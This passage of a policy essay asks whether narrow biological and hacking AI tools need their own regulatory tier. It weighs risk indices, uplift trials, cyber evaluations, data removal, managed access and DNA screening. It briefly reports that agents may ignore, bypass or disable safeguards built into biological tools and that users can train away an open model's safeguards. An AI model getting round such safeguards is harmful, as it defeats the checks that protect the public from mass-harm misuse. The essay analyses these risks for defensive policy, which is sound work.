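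The two policies would therefore restrict a university laboratory that used its own tool far more than a stranger who downloaded it. If C's makers depend on federal grants, they will have to buy from a listed supplier even when they order DNA for a harmless enzyme. A privately funded user could download C and order DNA for one of its designs from a company that does no checks.

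## Whether dangerous narrow AI needs its own tier

The UK, the US, the EU, South Korea, China, Japan and India have no binding safety tier for narrow models that could help someone cause mass harm. The UK government named such a category in 2024 but attached no duties to it, and the US policy on DNA orders takes effect when someone buys DNA, not when a laboratory publishes a model. The argument for a separate tier has three premises:

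1. Some narrow models add materially to the risk of mass harm.
2. Rules based on generality, size and company revenue miss those models.
3. Duties on the models' developers would reduce the risk at a tolerable cost.

The argument for a separate tier is stronger for biological tools than for hacking tools. It is weakest on cost, which depends on how heavy the tier's duties are.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, made an early case for action on these tools. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, by Smith, Rose and colleagues, called them "narrow but highly capable" and warned that people could misuse them at several steps in developing a biological weapon.

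### The index of biological tools

In September 2025, CLTR and the research organisation RAND Europe published a risk index of AI-enabled biological tools. Zakaria (2026) explains the method in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The researchers divided the field into eight categories, such as protein engineering, vaccine design and laboratory automation, and found 1,131 tools from 76 countries. They picked 57 of the most advanced for closer study. They scored each one on how useful its capabilities would be for misuse and on how mature and available it was, then combined the scores into one of three ratings.

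| Rating | Number of tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

According to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of that year's *International AI Safety Report*, 8 of the 13 tools in the top band were fully open source. Only 3 percent of 375 tools had any safeguards.

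The researchers chose the 57 tools for being advanced, so the 23 percent figure doesn't apply to all 1,131. A regulator starting from the index would therefore need to worry about a few dozen tools, not hundreds. The regulator would have to update the list often, because most of the 57 had come out in the 18 months before the research.

The ratings are also expert judgements about a tool's potential for misuse. A red rating means a tool has worrying functions and people can readily get and use it, but nobody has measured how much it would help an attacker. Because availability counts towards the score, a developer could presumably get a lower-risk rating by withholding the tool's weights, without changing what the tool does. That is reasonable in a measure of risk, but a legislator who copied the scoring would favour closed tools over open ones, perhaps without meaning to.

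RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes existing assessments as "mostly static and descriptive". RAND is building a website that will track new tools continuously, and it will share the detailed assessments only with trusted governments.

Laboratory results are better evidence than ratings. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which scientists used adapted versions of the Evo models to design viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the designs worked. These viruses don't infect people, but they show that such models can produce more than plausible-looking text. Progress since then seems to have been gradual. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) found "steady, incremental progress" in biological tools in its spring 2026 review of the field.

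### What the tools still require of their users

A tier for all biological AI would be far too wide. The Congressional Research Service notes that AI-generated designs may not be viable, in which case they may present no danger. Lee and colleagues write that the output of current tools often still needs extensive filtering, followed by laboratory screening and validation. They exclude many common tools from their threat model because these tools only display or annotate existing molecules.

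The need for expertise limits who can misuse a tool more than it limits the harm a skilled person could do. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* makes this point by distinguishing tools that lower the skill needed for an attack from tools that advance the science and so make deadlier attacks possible. A state weapons programme, which already has trained staff and a laboratory, might gain a lot from a better design tool.

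The laboratory work may also shrink. If one design in 500 works, a laboratory has to test about 500 on average to find a good one, compared with about 20 if one in 20 works. Lee and colleagues expect the overall risk to grow as tools become more accurate and need fewer attempts.

The first premise is therefore plausible for a small group of design tools, mainly when used by people with some training. The evidence is indirect and does not prove that the 13 red tools would work as weapons.

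### Evidence about general-purpose models

A regulator with few staff might still do better to focus on general-purpose models. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that these models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers lower barriers to misuse the most immediate danger and attributes them to language models and open-source biological tools together.

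The largest public experiment on this question found a smaller effect than many people expected. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks related to making viruses. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

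Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. Because so few people finished, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates was wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could have cut the chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

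People with AI tended to get further through the individual steps. In a later analysis pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the range of uncertainty included no benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial used models from mid-2025, and today's models are much stronger. It also tested chatbots, not design tools, so it can't show which of the two is more dangerous. But it suggests that a model's high score on a biology exam is poor evidence of what a novice can do with the model's help.

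The results on hacking are much clearer. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the Institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the model's fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

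The Institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real attack on a well-defended company would be harder, but a rise from no successes to success in every run is too large to dismiss. OpenAI (2026) had already announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework.

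Both models are general-purpose, so the results are a reason to regulate frontier AI, not to create a tier for narrow hacking tools. The results are also relevant to System D, the mid-sized model trained to find software flaws. In an earlier study, the AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models had come closer to the frontier in hacking than in 2025, when they were 6 to 10 months behind. It cautioned that open models might not repeat the most recent jumps. If they do repeat them, a smaller developer could soon publish a model with abilities that only OpenAI has now. A threshold based on hacking tests would cover such a model whether it was narrow or general.

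### Whether existing rules really miss the tools

The second premise is largely correct. The US state laws exclude System B, the nonprofit's biological sequence model, and System C, the university's protein-design tool, regardless of the developer's size. The revoked US threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models would have covered B but not C. GovAI calls it an open question how well compute predicts the danger of biological tools, and Zakaria adds that controls on advanced chips may have little effect on these tools.

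However, the missing category need not be *narrow* AI. Zakaria also argues that the boundaries between design tools, biological foundation models and general AI are blurring, and that rigid categories miss risks where these types overlap. A developer could combine a protein-design tool with a chatbot too small for the frontier tier, then argue that the product was no longer narrow. If that argument succeeded, neither tier would cover the product.

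A legislator could avoid this problem by defining the tier by what a model can do, regardless of its breadth. For example, the law might cover any model that materially helps someone design a dangerous biological agent. Regulators would not have to decide whether Evo 2 is general-purpose, which experts dispute, but someone would have to test or assess what each model can do, which is difficult for biological tools.

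The law already punishes people who misuse these tools, and some DNA suppliers screen their orders. But prosecution comes after the harm, and screening still has large gaps.

### AI agents that run biological tools

Many biological tools have no simple interface, and the user has to prepare data, choose settings and interpret errors. An AI agent could do some of this work for someone who lacks the training.

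Lee and colleagues tested how well seven leading models could choose and operate these tools. They asked 61 questions about which tool suited a given purpose, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended form. Many models scored about 80 percent when the question asked what a tool does, but all of them did worse when it described a realistic project. The researchers then asked the models to operate two tools that the risk index had rated as a high priority. The models often succeeded, but not reliably, and giving them more biological information did not consistently help. The researchers did not check whether any of the resulting designs would work.

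Closed models often refused to help, or their developers' filters blocked the request, especially when a task involved viruses. Regulating the agent's developer can therefore help prevent misuse, and it may be enough to stop a novice who depends on a commercial chatbot.

Safeguards on AI agents don't stop every user of a dangerous narrow tool. An expert can run the tool without an agent, and someone else can download an open-weight agent and train away its safeguards. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, also warns that agents may increasingly be able to approximate a restricted tool from published papers and open software, or help a novice build a new one. In that case the user is also the tool's developer, and a tier for tool developers would have no effect on anyone who meant harm.

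Regulating only the tool has a similar weakness. The Forum cites RAND experiments suggesting that safeguards inside a biological tool are unlikely to be enough on their own, because an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them. The Forum recommends combining them with controls on the agent, such as access limits, extra authorisation, activity logs and human review for riskier work. Monitoring an agent also differs from monitoring a chatbot, because the warning signs may be spread over many small actions and not appear in any one request.

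Nobody has clear responsibility for the combination of an agent and a biological tool. The Forum concludes that "No single entity can manage these intersectional risks independently." It says that its members can't monitor every biological tool but can watch how their own agents use them. The claim that they can't monitor every tool serves the members' interests, but it is also true. The US state laws put duties only on the frontier model's developer, so if the agent runs on a model below the compute threshold, neither that model's developer nor the biological tool's developer has any duties under those laws.

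A sensible division of responsibility would follow what each party can see. The agent's developer can record which tools the agent uses and stop suspicious work. The tool's developer knows the tool best and can warn others about its dangerous functions. When both the agent and the tool have open weights and run on a private computer, neither developer can see how they are used, and the DNA supplier may be the first outsider able to notice suspicious work.

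### The cost to open science

New duties would fall mostly on academic teams, which rarely have lawyers or security staff. Pharmaceutical companies usually keep their tools and data private already, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), so open tools from universities and research institutes are the greater concern.

The paperwork could be quite small. In 2024, the US Commerce Department's estimate for its proposed reporting rule worked out at about 330 hours a year for each large AI company. If each of the 13 red tools took its developers as long, the total would be

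13 × 330 = 4,290 hours a year

This is roughly the work of two full-time employees, spread over several countries. Finding out which tools belong in the tier would also take work, because the developers of many harmless tools would have to check. RAND plans a free calculator that gives developers a rough risk rating for their tool. If checking took an hour for each of the 1,131 tools, it would add 1,131 hours.

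Restricting publication would hinder research much more than the paperwork would. Scientists use open weights to check each other's results, adapt models to new diseases and work without a company's permission. Steph Guerra of RAND told Axios that biological data is open because biology is "for discovery and saving lives", but she favours limiting access to the data most easily misused while spending heavily on data for curing diseases.

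A tier would also not affect copies that people have already downloaded. At least eight of the 13 red tools were fully open, and no government can recall the downloaded copies. Supporters can fairly reply that the field changes quickly. If most of the leading tools are less than 18 months old, a rule for new releases would soon cover most of the best ones. The older tools would still work, however.

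Developers in other countries could also publish similar tools. The 57 tools in the index came from 24 countries, so a tier in the UK or the US alone would leave many of them out. The third premise is therefore hard to defend if the duties include a ban on open weights, but much easier to defend if a developer only has to notify a government and run some tests.

### Limits on new pathogen data

Some researchers would control the training data instead of the models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels for biological data, each with stricter access rules than the one below.

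| Level | Roughly what it contains | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
| 2 | Data on the dangerous properties of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users prove their identity |
| 3 | The same for viruses likely to infect people | Approval for each use |
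| 4 | Data on changes that make likely pandemic viruses more dangerous | Advance screening |

The rules would apply only to newly created data, and a government would lift them for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. At the upper levels, scientists would send their code to a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that keeps the data inside and releases only checked results. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data should stay there too. For those models, the data rule would have much the same effect as a ban on open weights.

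They want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board whose rules would bind all scientists, not only those with federal grants. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal. The deadline matters because committees can take months to answer a request under existing US rules for human genetic data. Congress would also pay to build the secure system so that small laboratories could afford to comply.

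Controlling pathogen data has an advantage over regulating models. Code is easy to copy, but producing good pathogen data takes a laboratory, money and skill, so fewer people can do it. Controls would also make it harder to use the data to add dangerous abilities to an open model later. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers could then release such models with less worry.

The proposal mainly assumes that a model can't acquire a dangerous ability without data closely related to it. Bloomfield and colleagues admit this may be wrong. Some models already predict how well viruses will do from genetic sequences alone, and enormous collections of sequences are public. If models can learn enough from those, limits on new data will achieve little. The limits would also need support from every country with a large biology sector, since a file published in one country is available in all of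 them.

Congress has been more interested in making biological data easier to use than in restricting access to it. The Congressional Research Service describes a Senate bill, S. 4069, that would direct NIST to help make certain biological datasets ready for AI models. The two aims are compatible if the same standards specify who may have the data.

### Removing hazardous data

Developers can leave dangerous material out of training data without waiting for a law. The makers of ESM3, a large protein model, removed viral proteins from its training data, and the model did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Leaving dangerous viruses out of Evo 2's training data had a similar effect. Bloomfield and colleagues cite both as early evidence that removal works.

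But some of the same researchers partly undid the removal by training Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people. It then got better at predicting other such viruses that it had not seen. Removal also makes a model less useful for vaccine research, which matters if the model would otherwise have been good at it.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried the same thing with hacking. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, The Next Web reported in October. Measured by failures, the effect looks larger, because they doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent of the test. But the previous model had scored only 33 percent. Removing the data took away

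(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33) ≈ 17 percent

of the improvement. The model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor when Moonshot published the weights in November.

Removing data probably works less well for hacking because hacking overlaps with ordinary programming, which developers want their models to learn. Knowledge of particular viruses is easier to separate from the rest of biology. A law requiring data removal would therefore suit B better than D. Even for B, it would only delay someone who had the missing data and knew how to train a model.

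### Managed access

Under managed access, a developer offers the most dangerous functions only to people it has checked. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), developed for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), combines rating a tool's risk, setting different levels of access and verifying that users are legitimate. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* treats access as a continuum from open-source to closed. A university could, for example, publish the ordinary version of a tool and run a riskier one on its own server for approved colleagues.

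Managed access suits C better than a ban on publication. A vaccine researcher could still use the tool, and the university could cut off a user who behaved suspiciously. But the university would have to pay for the server and decide whom to trust, and scientists from less well-known institutions might find it hard to get approval. A single leak of the weights would defeat these controls. If agents become able to rebuild restricted tools from public sources, as the Frontier Model Forum fears, managed access will delay misuse for less time.

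Few tools have any safeguards, so voluntary adoption seems unlikely to be enough. Research funders could make managed access a condition of grants for the riskiest tools without waiting for a new law, though this would not affect private developers.

### Screening or a tier

The alternatives differ most in what they can do about models that people already have.

| Measure | Effect on models already downloaded | Who bears most of the cost |
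|---|---|---|
| Duties on tool developers | None | Academic teams |
| Limits on new pathogen data | Makes some later training harder | Laboratories that produce the data, and taxpayers |
| Removing hazardous training data | None | Scientists who need the missing abilities |
| Managed access | None | Developers and their users |
| Screening DNA orders | Can stop a design from any model | DNA suppliers and their customers |

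A government that could adopt only one of these measures should choose compulsory screening, because it covers designs from models already in circulation and interferes least with publishing. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that screening methods have to keep adapting as AI design tools improve.

Relying on screening alone would be risky for the same reason. Screeners need to know what new tools can produce, ideally before the tools are widely available. A modest tier could help by giving officials advance notice. A model would fall into the tier if it had a capability on a short list of dangerous ones, and its developer would then have to tell a government reviewer before publishing the weights. For the few most worrying models, the reviewer could also ask for computer-based tests, a short delay so that screening companies can update their software, or managed access. This follows Heim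 and Koessler's principle that a crude trigger should lead to a light duty, and that heavier duties should apply only after a closer look.

A public list of the most dangerous tools might serve as a guide for criminals. RAND sensibly plans to share its detailed assessments only with governments, but developers need to know how their own tools were assessed. A regulator could publish the criteria and tell each developer its result privately. It could also let developers appeal, which the NSA's system for models capable of hacking does not.

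Such a tier would probably require the nonprofit behind B to give notice, because B can design new genetic sequences. The reviewer might accept the nonprofit's removal of dangerous viruses as one of several safeguards. The tier would also cover the toxicity model, which falls outside other laws, regardless of its size. D would need a cyber threshold, and E, the abuse-image model, would need a criminal ban. C's makers would fill in a short self-assessment and publish their tool as before, unless the assessment showed a listed capability.
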